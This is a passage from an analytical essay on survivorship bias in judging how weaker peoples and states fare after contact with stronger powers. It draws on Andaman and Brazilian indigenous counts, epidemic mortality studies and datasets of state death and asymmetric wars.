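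Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survivors do not need to correct their estimate in this way. He grants that if the true rate is fixed, survivors will tend to find fewer catastrophes in their past than expected at that rate. But their long survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel.

The mathematics is short. Suppose that n periods have passed with k eruptions, none of them fatal. The probability of this is

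(number of ways to arrange k eruptions in n periods) × Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ.

Someone comparing possible values of P can ignore Qᵏ, since it is the same for all of them. The rest is the formula for tossing a biased coin, and the value of P that best fits the evidence is k/n, the observed frequency. With two eruptions in 22 periods, the evidence is about 5,000 times more probable if P is 1 in 11 than if it is 1 in 2. The survivors should therefore estimate P at near 1 in 11 and not multiply that figure by 5.5.

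Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's geology and whose existence never depended on what happened there. He argues that the Martian should estimate the chance of an eruption just as a person estimates the bias of a coin. He expects this step to be controversial, because eruptions, unlike ordinary coin tosses, affect how many people ever exist. The Martian and the human have essentially the same evidence about eruptions, so he thinks they should reach the same estimate. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* also concludes that the simple estimate is probably fine, but admits a high chance of having missed something.

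If Thomas is right, Freitas-Groff's list of inventions is more useful than it seemed. The list could never have included an invention that caused human extinction, but a long run of inventions that didn't would still be evidence that such inventions seldom do. The list might mislead for other reasons, such as the differences between AI and the inventions on it.

The dispute hardly matters for encounters between peoples. Ćirković and colleagues apply their correction only to hazards that could have destroyed the human species or its ancestors, and no recorded conquest came close to doing that. When a people died out, others remained who might have noticed. A historian studying its fate is in the Martian's position, and could find evidence of the destruction if any survived. The difficulty is the ordinary loss of traces, which Ćirković and colleagues treat as a separate problem and compare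 to erosion.

One of Thomas's other examples fits the vanished peoples better. A researcher finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and observes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is weak evidence about the diet, because he chose people who had already lived to 100. If he had picked the ten at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100, it would have been good evidence. Judging the danger of contact from the small peoples that exist today has the same problem, because all of them survived it. A fairer test would start with the peoples who were there when the newcomers arrived and find out what happened to each.

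## Two regions where the vanished peoples can be counted

Historians can come close to that test in the Andaman Islands and Brazil, where surviving lists of the local peoples include many that later disappeared. Readers can therefore count the losses as well as the survivors.

### The Andaman Islands after 1858

When the British founded their first permanent settlement in the Andamans, at Port Blair in 1858, at least fourteen native groups lived in the islands. Ten were Great Andamanese tribes, who spoke related languages and lived along the main chain of islands. The others were the Onge, the Jarawa, the Jangil and the Sentinelese.

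| Group | Early estimate | Later numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Great Andamanese, all ten tribes | 3,500 | 38 in 1994, 59 in 2020 |
| Kora (one of the ten) | 500 | Gone, though some people claim Kora ancestors |
| Bo (one of the ten) | 200 | A handful; the last speaker of the language died in 2010 |
| Cari (one of the ten) | 100 | 39 in 1901, 9 in 1931, a few descendants in 1994 |
| Jeru (one of the ten) | | A few descendants in 1994 |
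| Pucikwar (one of the ten) | | 50 in 1901, none in 1994 |
| Kede and the four remaining tribes | | None in 1994 |
| Jangil | | Gone by the early 1900s |
| Onge, Jarawa and Sentinelese | | About 500 to 780 altogether |

The early estimates are rough. Another puts the Great Andamanese at 5,000 in the late eighteenth century.

A list of today's Andaman peoples would have four entries: the Great Andamanese, Onge, Jarawa and Sentinelese. The survival rate on that list would be 100 per cent, as it is for any list of living peoples. On the full list of fourteen groups, six have survived, or 43 per cent. These are the Onge, the Jarawa, the Sentinelese, and the three Great Andamanese tribes that still had traceable members in 1994.

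The 43 per cent figure depends on what counts as a group and what counts as survival. If the Great Andamanese are one people, four of the five peoples survived, or 80 per cent. If survival means still living apart and speaking the group's own language, only three of the fourteen groups survived, or 21 per cent, because the Great Andamanese now speak mainly Hindi.

Some tribes disappeared partly by merging. As their numbers fell, the Great Andamanese married across tribal lines, and in 1949 the government moved all the survivors to a reservation on one small island. But merging only moves people from one tribe to another, so it cannot explain why the total population fell from 3,500 to 38. Disease, alcohol, colonial warfare and the loss of land all contributed, and the surviving figures do not separate their effects.

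Officials did not learn that the Bo and the Kora existed until they were preparing the 1901 census, more than forty years after the settlement began. A list drawn up in 1858 would have left out both tribes, and a tribe that died out before 1901 without meeting an official would still be missing from the list today.

Outsiders also decided where one group ended and the next began. Until the 1930s, writers often used the names "Jarawa" and "Onge" interchangeably, so it is unclear who the "Rutland Jarawa", now called the Jangil, were. If they were a branch of the Jarawa, the list has thirteen groups and the survival rate rises to 46 per cent.

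### What set the Sentinelese apart

People who find the Sentinelese reassuring have picked one group out of these fourteen. A random draw from the list would be eight times as likely to land on a group that had disappeared as on the Sentinelese.

The Sentinelese live on a separate island with no natural harbour, whereas the Great Andamanese lived on islands that the British were settling. The Sentinelese also attack people who land, and India now keeps outsiders away. All of these probably helped them survive, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered most.

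Distance from the settlement at Port Blair did not protect the neighbouring Cari, who lived at the northern end of the main island chain. By 1931 only nine were left. Isolation may not have been enough either. The Jangil, who lived in the interior of Rutland Island, seem to have had so little to do with the British that almost nothing is known about them, yet they were gone within about half a century. A single brief contact might have brought in an infection, or they may have had more contact than anyone recorded.

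The Sentinelese had already survived the ninety years of British rule that followed the settlement at Port Blair when India became independent in 1947, so Indian policy cannot explain how they got through that period. The policy also came too late for most of their neighbours, since by then the Jangil had vanished and the Great Andamanese nearly had. India could show restraint only towards the peoples that remained, which had either avoided the worst of the earlier contact or lived through it. Using that restraint to judge how the Andamanese fared after a stronger power arrived leaves out the period when most of the damage occurred.

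### Brazil's 230 groups

The list for Brazil is much longer. In 1957 the anthropologist Darcy Ribeiro, a researcher at the government's Indian Protection Service, published a study of what had happened to the country's indigenous peoples since 1900. According to Berta Ribeiro (1990), in *Perspectivas Etnológicas para Arqueólogos (1957-1988)*, he followed 230 tribes and found that 143 remained. The other 87 had become extinct, as *INDIANS IN BRAZIL* also reports. Counting only the groups alive in 1957 would again give a survival rate of 100 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the full list.

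Darcy Ribeiro worked from official records, his own fieldwork, and what officials and other researchers told him. According to Melatti's *População Indígena* (2004), Ribeiro placed each living group in a size band, from fewer than 50 people to more than 2,000. He had no data for 33 groups, so he assumed that each had 500 members. His total came to between 68,100 and 99,700 people, including 16,500 from that assumption. The count of groups is therefore more reliable than the count of people, although it also has problems.

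He also sorted the groups by their degree of contact with Brazilian society. In Melatti's regional tables, which draw on his list, 34 of the living groups were isolated, 27 had intermittent contact, 45 had permanent contact, and 35 were integrated. (These add up to 141 because the list and the published totals differ slightly.) Another classification was based on the kind of economic frontier that had reached each group (farming, ranching or the collection of forest products).

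These figures cannot be used to compare the risks of different levels of contact, because the classes of 1957 describe only the surviving groups, many of which had probably changed class since 1900. More of the survivors had permanent contact than were isolated, but that does not show that permanent contact was safer. Comparing the risks would require sorting all 230 groups by their situation in 1900 and working out what share of each class had died out by 1957.

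### Extinct peoples with living members

Darcy Ribeiro's 1957 list marked some groups as extinct that still existed. Melatti compares it with a list that the Instituto Socioambiental, a Brazilian non-governmental organisation, published in 2000. The later list gives populations for 24 of the groups Ribeiro marked extinct, about 9,400 people in total. If all 24 are among the 87 groups counted as extinct, the number of extinctions falls to 63 and the survival rate rises from 62 to 73 per cent.

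The discrepancy has several causes. Darcy Ribeiro sometimes made mistakes; for example, he listed two peoples called Kanamari and recorded the wrong one as extinct. Other groups may have been living across a border. The Kokama and the Manchineri, for instance, are far more numerous in Peru than in Brazil. In the north-east and east, communities that had stopped presenting themselves as indigenous under pressure from their neighbours later reclaimed the identity. The Pataxó Hãhãhãe, whom Ribeiro thought extinct, had 2,050 members in 2000.

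There were errors in the other direction too. Melatti identifies at least five names on the 1957 list as names for branches of a single people, the Yanomami, whose name was not yet in general use. Near the border with Guyana and Suriname, five names had dropped off the list by 2000. Melatti does not think those groups died out, as neighbours such as the Waiwai, who gathered around a Protestant mission, seem to have absorbed them. Anyone who only matched names between the lists would count them as five extinctions.

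The list also left out peoples outsiders had not yet met. Darcy Ribeiro knew of no groups along the upper Aripuanã river, in the western Amazon. By 2000, six were known there, with about 1,500 members. Leaving them out made the survival rate look too low, because they were alive in 1957 but were missing from both the original list and the count of survivors.

Such errors can last a long time once other writers repeat the total. The *World Directory of Minorities and Indigenous Peoples* says that contact "exterminated" a reported 87 groups in the first half of the twentieth century, which cannot be right if some of them have thousands of living members between them. Melatti thinks the 1957 study also misled people about the future. It was meant to correct the comfortable belief that most indigenous people had simply intermarried with other Brazilians, when disease, war and slavery had killed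 a great many. But it convinced readers that the remaining groups were doomed. Their recorded population instead grew from under 100,000 to about 337,000 by 2000, partly because people reclaimed indigenous identities and counting improved.

### When the list begins

A more basic limitation is that Darcy Ribeiro's list starts in 1900, four centuries after Europeans arrived in Brazil. The first peoples they reached lived along the coast and the main course of the Amazon, the most densely populated areas. Melatti reports that war, slavery and disease emptied both areas of indigenous people. Most of the peoples who met the Portuguese early had therefore disappeared before the list began, and those who remained tended to live in remote places.

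*Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) estimates that about 75 per cent of Brazil's known indigenous societies became extinct after colonisation, and that the indigenous population fell by more than 95 per cent. It counts 238 contacted societies today. If those are the surviving quarter, there were once about 950 known societies. The *World Directory* gives similar figures of up to 1,000 tribes before colonisation and 197 now.

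| Starting list for Brazil | Groups on the list | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Groups alive today | 238 | 100% |
| Groups listed for 1900 | 230 | 62% by 1957, or 73% if 24 were wrongly recorded as extinct |
| Known societies since colonisation began | About 950 | 25% |
| Estimated tribes before colonisation | Up to 1,000 | 20% |

A writer could quote any figure from 20 to 100 per cent and cite a respectable source. The lower figures cover the whole period of contact, so they come closer to showing how weak peoples fare when they meet strong ones. They are also the least certain, because nobody listed the peoples that existed in 1500. "Known" societies are only those that left a trace, so the 950 omits any people that vanished unrecorded.

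The best starting point for a more careful count may be a map that the ethnologist Curt Nimuendajú drew in 1943. According to Berta Ribeiro, it shows 1,400 tribes in Brazil and neighbouring countries, uses different lettering for living and extinct tribes, marks the places they had abandoned, and gives the dates of the documents that mention them. With those dates, a researcher could list every tribe on record by, say, 1700, whether or not it survived to 1900, and trace what became of it.

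### The crash and the rebound

Two quantitative studies describe what contact did to Amazonian peoples, mostly in the twentieth century. Hamilton and colleagues used repeated censuses of the 238 surviving societies in Brazil, leaving out 43 groups that straddle a national border. Their sample contains no extinct groups.

Even the surviving groups had lost many of their people. For 22 groups, population estimates made an average of 45 years before peaceful contact are 5.5 times as large as the populations at contact. Three in four of the census series that capture a decline caused by contact show a fall of more than 80 per cent. Another 24 groups were counted at contact and at least once more in the next twenty years. They had a median of 189 members at contact and then lost an average of 43 per cent.

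Most of them then recovered. The groups reached their lowest numbers an average of 8.6 years after contact, and about 85 per cent had grown overall since then, many at 3 to 4 per cent a year. Some of the growth came from immigration or the merging of separate groups. At 4 per cent a year, a people that has lost 80 per cent of its members needs about 41 years to regain its former size. The Munduruku, for example, declined by 93 per cent between 1875 and 1956, according to *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil*, but Melatti's tables list 7,500 of them in 2000.

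Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the surviving populations are "remarkably resilient", but their sample excludes any people that lost 80 per cent of its members and then died out. The 85 per cent therefore does not measure how likely a people was to recover from a crash. Suppose that 100 groups crashed, 60 died out, and 34 of the other 40 later grew. A study of living groups would report that 85 per cent had rebounded, although only 34 per cent of the groups that crashed had.

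The same problem affects their estimate of the smallest population that can sustain itself. They found the lowest recorded size of each of 128 surviving groups and took the median, 108 people. A typical survivor recovered from about that size. But if many other groups also fell to about 100 and then died out, 108 would be a dangerous size.

They also ran computer simulations of births and deaths over the century after contact, in which groups could die out. A group that started with two people had a 98 per cent chance of extinction, while one with more than 500 had almost none. These simulations are better evidence about the risk to small groups than a census of survivors. But their death rates after contact came from groups that survived. If the extinct groups had suffered worse epidemics, as seems likely, the simulations understate the risk of extinction.

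### What the epidemics depended on

*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) collects reports of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. The epidemics killed more than 11,000 people, and three quarters of them were of measles, influenza or malaria. A typical epidemic struck a group of 180 people and killed 32 of them within a year. On average, the epidemics killed 25 per cent of the population a year, but the rate ranged from less than 1 per cent to 97 per cent.

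Walker and colleagues do not say whether any of the 59 societies has since died out. Much of their information comes from the Instituto Socioambiental's descriptions of Brazil's indigenous peoples, which are likely to over-represent groups that still exist. The sample also includes no epidemic that killed an entire society within a year, although such epidemics may well have happened. If ten of them had gone unrecorded, including them would raise the average death rate from 25 to about 31 per cent. Walker and colleagues also left out several contacts that they say caused many deaths, because the documentation was poor.

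Death rates from epidemics fell as more time passed since a group's first peaceful contact. They also fell from one decade to the next, regardless of how long ago the contact had been. The statistical model estimates annual mortality at 24 per cent for a group contacted in 1963 and predicts 10 per cent for one contacted in 2015. But the calendar year and the time since contact, taken separately, each explain only 19 per cent of the variation in death rates.

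Part of the improvement probably reflects better health care. Kim Hill, one of the three researchers, was present within weeks of several first contacts. He concluded that a team could reduce deaths almost to zero by providing medical treatment around the clock and feeding the sick. When outsiders contacted a band of 25 Northern Ache in Paraguay in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists treated pneumonia with antibiotics, and one person died. Missionaries in Peru took good care of the Yora for up to six months, but dozens of Yora died within a few weeks after the missionaries went on leave.

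Recording all such deaths under "disease" would therefore hide an important cause. The newcomers brought the infections, usually without meaning to, but their later conduct affected how many people died. Forced migration, hunger and lack of medicine made epidemics worse. The Yora, who died of disease after the people caring for them had left, would be hard to classify in a dataset with separate categories for disease and mistreatment.

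Leaving a people alone has risks too. Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, point out that Brazil, Colombia and Peru avoid contact with isolated groups because they assume these groups are healthy and can sustain themselves. At least 50 such groups remain in lowland South America. Any count that lists the Sentinelese as survivors rests on the same assumption. India officially estimates that there are 50 Sentinelese, less than half the median size to which the Brazilian groups shrank before recovering.

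## What a principled class of strong–weak encounters would require

Someone compiling a worldwide class of strong–weak encounters would face the same choices as in Brazil (which groups to list, when to begin and what counts as extinction) and several more. They should make these choices before looking at outcomes. Otherwise they could settle each doubtful case in favour of the answer they expect.

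### Which parties to compare

A researcher can track what happens to a people, a polity (a group with its own government) or an expedition. Expeditions suited Kokotajlo's question about small forces. To learn how weaker parties fare, a researcher should instead track the people or polity that the newcomers reached, since even a failed expedition such as de Soto's could ruin the people it encountered.

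The unit can even determine which side was stronger. Arreguin-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* measures a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. Cortés landed with about 500 men, which gives a score of 250,000 if all of them were soldiers. An empire with three million people and 80,000 soldiers scores 240 billion, so the Aztecs would be stronger by almost a million to one. If the unit is instead the kingdom that sent Cortés, the scores are much closer.

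The formula also leaves out technology, which Arreguin-Toft treats as a multiplier of power. He thinks the omission makes little difference to his results, which cover wars since 1800, but it would matter a great deal in Mexico in 1519. A better measure here would combine weapons, transport and organisation with the number of soldiers each side could bring to the place where they met. It would also have to use only evidence from before the outcome, to avoid the catalogue's apparent mistake with Ming China.

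### When an encounter begins

Researchers should measure the capability gap at the start of the encounter, because the later gap is partly a result of the encounter. Arreguin-Toft leaves out the few wars in which the two sides became much more equal during the fighting. This suits his purpose, since he is trying to explain why a far stronger side sometimes loses. In a study of how weak peoples fare, the same rule would exclude peoples that saved themselves by buying guns or finding allies.

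An encounter should enter the class in the first year when two parties are in sustained contact and the gap between them exceeds a fixed threshold. Portuguese traders reached Japan in 1543, when Europeans had no great advantage over it. The gap was enormous by the time Commodore Perry's warships arrived in 1853, but a rule based on first contact would miss it.

The class must also include cases of trade, treaties, tribute and avoidance. Without them, researchers cannot estimate what share of encounters led to conquest. To include them, researchers need a sampling frame of every people and polity within reach of a strong power, because if they collect events instead, they will find mostly battles.

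### How to record the outcome

The outcomes that matter most are extinction, heavy loss of population, loss of self-rule and continued self-rule. A people can keep its own government while most of its members die, or lose its government and grow in number, so it is better to record population and self-rule on separate scales, each with several levels.

Self-rule needs to be measured in steps because it was often partial. *Before Colonization* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2025) finds that most of the nineteenth-century states it studies in Asia and West Africa ruled through vassals with a great deal of autonomy. Borders were fuzzy, and one ruler's authority could overlap with another's. There is often no good yes-or-no answer to whether such a vassal was independent, but a historian may be able to tell who collected its taxes, judged its crimes and decided whether it went to war.

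The class also needs a set date for measuring the outcome. A short horizon misses slow losses, while a long one includes later events that have little to do with the original encounter. Korea, Cambodia and Fiji all "died" as states and were later "resurrected", terms that the Asian Review of Books review of *Before Colonization* takes from the book. A researcher would count them as losses in 1920 and as survivors today. Reporting the outcome 10, 50 and 100 years after the encounter began would show both the loss and the recovery.

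Some encounters end early because a third party conquers the weaker side. In a hypothetical set of 100 weak polities, each beside a strong neighbour, the neighbours conquer 20 over fifty years, outside powers conquer 30 others, and 50 stay free. The neighbours' conquest rate is 20 per cent if a researcher counts all 100 polities, and 29 per cent if the researcher drops the 30 that outsiders took. The rate of conquest by anyone, neighbour or outsider, is 50 per cent.

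Event history analysis offers a compromise by estimating the chance of conquest by a neighbour in each year among the polities still at risk. A polity that falls to an outsider counts until that year and then leaves the calculation. The simplest version assumes that polities conquered by outsiders were otherwise no more likely than the rest to fall to their neighbours.

One finding from Fazal's (2004) event history analysis of why states disappear, *State Death in the International System*, casts doubt on that assumption. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and gain an advantage. The neighbour may therefore attack partly because of the third party, so researchers should report separate rates for conquest by the neighbour and conquest by anyone.

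### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in more than 300 societies. Francis Galton asked how many of them were independent cases, since several peoples might have taken a custom from the same source. Researchers call this Galton's problem. It affects strong–weak encounters because a conqueror can use the same method on many peoples, and other conquerors can copy it, as Pizarro probably copied Cortés. Weak parties learn from one another too. Japan's rulers knew that Britain had defeated China in 1842 when they decided not to fight Perry.

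Statisticians have a rough correction. If n cases fall into clusters of m, and outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the cases carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose that ten conquerors each met 20 peoples, and that the correlation is 0.3. The 200 encounters are then worth about 30. If 60 per cent of them ended in conquest, the usual margin of error is 18 percentage points instead of 7. Researchers can also recalculate the rate with each conqueror left out in turn. If the rate drops sharply without Spain, it is largely a fact about Spain.

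### Four hard cases

The table shows the results of applying these rules to four cases. The second column uses the polity as the unit and a fifty-year horizon, and each of the other columns changes one of those choices.

| Weaker party and start | Polity, after 50 years | Different unit | Different horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moriori, 1835 | Under foreign rule, with over 90% of the people gone | Outside the class, if a polity needs 10,000 members | After one year, under foreign rule but mostly alive |
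| Ethiopia, 1885 | Independent | Partly under Italian rule, if the unit is the Tigrinya-speaking people | After 55 years, under Italian occupation |
| Japan, 1853 | Independent | Gone by 1868, if the unit is the Tokugawa government | After 95 years, under American occupation |
| Tlaxcala, 1519 | Subject to Spain, with its own council | On the winning side, if the unit is Cortés's expedition | After two years, a victorious ally |

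About 1,700 Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. Late in 1835, some 900 Māori displaced by earlier wars arrived with guns on a European ship. The Moriori outnumbered them almost two to one but kept an ancestral ban on killing. The Māori killed several hundred and enslaved the rest, and by 1862 only about 100 Moriori remained.

Arreguin-Toft's formula would give the Moriori a score of zero however numerous they were, because they had no armed force. The final outcome is also debatable. When the last person with only Moriori ancestors died in 1933, many New Zealanders considered the people extinct, but hundreds identify as Moriori today. Britain annexed the islands in 1842, but this third party's intervention did not cut the encounter short. A colonial court later made the conquest permanent by awarding almost all the land to the Māori.

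Whether Ethiopia is coded as independent depends on the choice of horizon. Italy occupied the Red Sea port of Massawa in February 1885, and fifty years later Ethiopia was independent, thanks largely to its victory at Adwa. Eight months after that, in October 1935, Italy invaded again, and it held the country until British and Ethiopian forces drove it out in 1941. Two of the four weaker parties in the table, Ethiopia and Japan, are therefore independent at a horizon of 50 years, but only Japan is at 55. At 60 years Ethiopia is independent again.

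The choice of unit also matters. Italy kept Eritrea after Adwa, so the border divided Tigrinya speakers. Ethiopia was also a strong party itself, and in the same decades it took over small Oromo kingdoms to its south-west, such as Gomma and Gumma. A class that includes Adwa as a weak party's success should also include those kingdoms as weak parties that lost.

Japan stayed independent but signed treaties in the 1850s that limited its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. It ended the exemption in 1899 and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. A researcher who recorded only "independent" would miss half a century of restrictions. The American occupation after 1945 followed a war that Japan had started as a great power, so Japan's status 95 years after Perry arrived reveals little about the danger he posed.

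The Tokugawa government that signed the first treaties fell in 1868, which some definitions would count as a state death. Lemke's *How States Die* includes "territorial contenders", groups that control land without outside recognition or keep a government out of it. Gleditsch notes in a review of the book that Lemke also counts a state as dead when such a contender replaces its government. The domains of Satsuma and Chōshū, which led the overthrow of the Tokugawa, might qualify as territorial contenders.

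Tlaxcala was a small confederation surrounded by the Aztec empire. Its warriors fought Cortés in 1519, then joined him and helped him take Tenochtitlan. In 1521 it looked like a weak state that had beaten a powerful enemy by choosing the right ally. Fifty years later it was subject to Spain. It had kept its own council and some unusual privileges, but epidemics had killed a large share of its people.

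*When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy. Tlaxcala died by that definition, although it governed much of its own daily life. It also belongs in the class twice, as the weaker party against the Aztecs and then against Spain. A researcher who enters it only once has to decide whether it won or lost, and there is a good case for either.

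### What lists of states leave out

Existing datasets show how much the inclusion rules affect the results, although nobody designed them to answer this question. Many scholars of international relations use the list of states in the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership (v2024)* (2025). For years before 1920, it includes only states that had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions at a set rank with both Britain and France.

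The diplomatic requirement comes close to selecting on the outcome. Britain and France had the largest colonial empires of the period, and the list omits any polity that either of them annexed before exchanging diplomats with it. Ethiopia qualified partly because it had defeated Italy, since both countries established permanent missions there only after that victory.

For 1820 the list contains 23 states, all in Europe and the Americas, while Butcher and Griffiths put the number at about 219. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011* (Griffiths and Butcher, 2013) criticised the diplomatic requirement and the exclusion of many mid-sized states, and its own rules produced 363 states. *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020) lowered the minimum population from 100,000 to 10,000. It also required that a state be autonomous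 and that its sovereignty be either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant outsiders. Version 2 has 482 entries.

All 120 added entries had ended by 1944. Presumably the small states that lasted were already on the list, since most later joined the United Nations. The first version therefore had a survivorship bias, which its makers exposed only when they looked for smaller states. If about 195 entries are today's states, the surviving share falls from 54 per cent of the 362 entries carried over from the first version to 40 per cent of all 482.

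States often end for reasons other than conquest by a much stronger power. The International System(s) Dataset distinguishes colonisation, conquest, voluntary unification, dissolution and partition, and a researcher would have to separate these before calculating a base rate. Nine of the added entries are German states that end on 18 August 1866, when they joined an alliance under Prussia. Those nine deaths came from a single event, so they are not independent cases, which is known as Galton's problem. The Balinese kingdom of Gianyar appears three times because it lost and regained its independence.

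Some endings are also hard to interpret. Four Māori polities end on 28 October 1835, and a state called New Zealand covers 1835 to 1840. Northern chiefs signed a declaration of independence that October day, so the four polities "died" without a foreign power taking them over. Tonga ends in 1900, when Britain took charge of its foreign relations, although Tonga kept its own king.

A minimum population of 10,000 still excludes the Moriori, the Sentinelese and most of the peoples in the Brazilian count. To include such small groups, researchers would need regional lists like the one Darcy Ribeiro compiled.

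Fazal's *State Membership in the International System* revised the Correlates of War list differently, keeping the population requirement but accepting a treaty of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France as recognition. This added polities and gave many others an earlier starting date. Her *State Death* used the revised list and found that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist.

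Fazal's 2004 study also found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival, which is evidence against the view that a capability gap is enough to predict conquest. But she studied members of the international system, which had mostly been strong or useful enough to gain recognition. Leaving out the weakest polities could hide much of the effect of power, just as Collier and Mahoney's cut-off hid most of the effect in their invented data. Her finding that violent state death nearly stopped after 1945 is harder to attribute to this selection, and it means that any base rate depends heavily on the period.

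| Dataset | What a case needs | Size | Outcome recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War | Before 1920, over 500,000 people and missions with Britain and France | 243 entries | Dates of entry and exit |
| Fazal | The same population, with a treaty accepted as recognition | More than Correlates of War | Whether the state died |
| Butcher and Griffiths | 10,000 people, autonomy and accepted sovereignty | 482 entries | When and how the state ended |
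| Arreguin-Toft | A war with 1,000 battle deaths a year and a power ratio of at least 5 to 1 | 200 wars | Which side won |

The figure of 243 comes from the *cw_system dataset* (2025), a version of the list for statistical software. None of the four datasets records what happened to a people after its state ended.

### Why wars are a biased sample

Arreguin-Toft's dataset comes closest to a class of strong–weak encounters because it sets a minimum capability gap. He requires a power ratio of 10 to 1, then halves the stronger side's score because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. The stronger side won 71.5 per cent of the 200 wars between 1800 and 2003, but won less often over time.

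| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

The four periods contain 198 of the 200 wars. The other two are Afghanistan in 2002 and Iraq in 2003, and the total of 71.5 per cent is correct only if both are counted as victories for the stronger side. The Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021, so a twenty-year horizon would change that war to a defeat for the stronger side.

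These figures measure how often the stronger side wins once a large war has begun. Many encounters never become wars, so the figures do not measure how often weak parties lose their independence. For example, the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940 without a war. A list of wars would omit these three losses, which a list of states would include.

The threshold of 1,000 battle deaths also removes many violent encounters. *HCD codebook v1* (2023), the guide to a dataset that matches several lists of wars to Butcher and Griffiths's states, explains that the threshold counts only armed personnel, including those who died of disease as a result of the war, and not civilians. The conquest of the Moriori would fail this test both because the victims were unarmed and because there were too few of them.

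The win rate in wars is weak evidence about encounters as a whole, as two invented histories show. Each has 100 encounters and 30 wars, and the stronger side wins 21 of the wars, or 70 per cent.

| Outcome for the weaker party | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted without a war | 50 | 10 |
| Destroyed without a war | 10 | 5 |
| Lost a war | 21 | 21 |
| Won a war | 9 | 9 |
| Left alone | 10 | 55 |
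| Total that submitted, lost or died out | 81 | 36 |

Someone who had only the war records could not tell the two histories apart.

Wars may also be an unusual subset of strong–weak encounters, because weak parties have some choice about whether to fight. Suppose that 60 of 100 weak parties have a 5 per cent chance of winning and 40 have a 40 per cent chance. If all of them fight, the stronger side wins 81 per cent of the wars. If the 60 with the lower chance submit, the stronger side wins only 60 per cent, even though no party's strength has changed.

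Correcting for this would be easy if weak parties fought only when they had a good chance of winning. Allen and Fordham (2011), in *From Melos to Baghdad*, note that most bargaining models of war predict something similar, because two sides that know who would win should settle rather than fight. Yet relatively weak states have often refused the demands of dominant powers. Allen and Fordham tested several explanations on two datasets of military disputes and international crises. They found evidence that weak states refuse when they doubt the stronger state's threat. They also found support for explanations based on what states value, such as sovereignty and territory, which some may defend even when they expect to lose.

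Their work shows that a simple correction is impossible, because a weak party's decision to fight reveals only a little about its chance of winning. Their datasets also begin with a threat or a crisis, so they omit cases in which a weak state gave way before anyone threatened it.

A war dataset can miss many confrontations between strong and weak states. Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* lists 30 crises between 1950 and 2011 in which the United States threatened or used force against a much weaker state. In 23 of them, the United States tried coercion, using threats or limited force to make the target comply. The targets resisted about half the time, and about half of those cases ended only in war, which makes roughly six wars. In the other seven crises, the United States took its objectives by force, which Haun also calls war. A war dataset could therefore contain at most about 13 of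 the 30 crises, and fewer if it required 1,000 battle deaths.

Haun thinks weak states resist mainly when a demand threatens the survival of the state or its rulers. A leader who gives up territory may lose the country, and one who looks weak may face a coup. The stronger side can also prefer war. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the White House feared that Saddam Hussein would give in and keep his best troops. A sample of wars therefore overrepresents strong states' extreme demands.

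This bias might explain part of the trend in Arreguin-Toft's figures. He argues that how the two sides' strategies interact matters more than their relative power, and he considers explanations such as the spread of modern weapons and democracies' greater reluctance to fight brutally. But if strong states stopped annexing easy targets after 1945, as Fazal's results suggest, the remaining wars would have been harder to win. The stronger side would then have won less often even if its chance against any given opponent had stayed the same. Testing this would require records of the weak parties that nobody attacked.

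### Whether a class can be neutral

A sceptic may object that no set of rules is neutral because each one assumes a theory. The Correlates of War rule assumes that a state matters once the main European powers deal with it. Someone who thinks disease explains most collapses will want to follow peoples, while someone who stresses political organisation will want to follow polities. Gleditsch reports that Lemke's results fit the idea of a rule-based international society better than realism, the theory that states compete for power with no authority above them. Lemke used a list that included contenders other scholars had left out, so the choice of unit may have affected which theory fit better.

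The objection is correct, but researchers can reduce the problem by publishing their rules before they code any cases and reporting the results under several versions of those rules. With three units, three time horizons and three ways of treating third parties, they would have 27 estimates of how often the weaker party lost. If all 27 lay between 60 and 75 per cent, people with different theories could agree that weaker parties usually lost. If they ranged from 30 to 85 per cent, the researchers could check which choice caused the spread. People who disagree about Cortés and the Sentinelese might then find that their disagreement is over whether to measure outcomes after ten years or a hundred.

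Publishing the rules first works less well for history than for a laboratory experiment, because the researchers already know how the famous encounters ended. A person who wants conquest to look common can choose a long horizon knowing that it will count Ethiopia, which was occupied in 1940, as conquered. Obscure cases reduce this problem, so most of the sample should be drawn at random from a long list, with famous cases included only if they are drawn. It would also help if people who expected different answers wrote the rules together.

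Researchers who apply the same criteria can still disagree about the cases. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz, in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, rechecked the Correlates of War list of 95 interstate wars using the project's own criteria. They concluded that more than 30 per cent of the cases needed at least one basic fact revised, such as who took part, who started the war, who won or whether there had been a war at all. Interstate wars are usually far better documented than a small people's first decades of contact.

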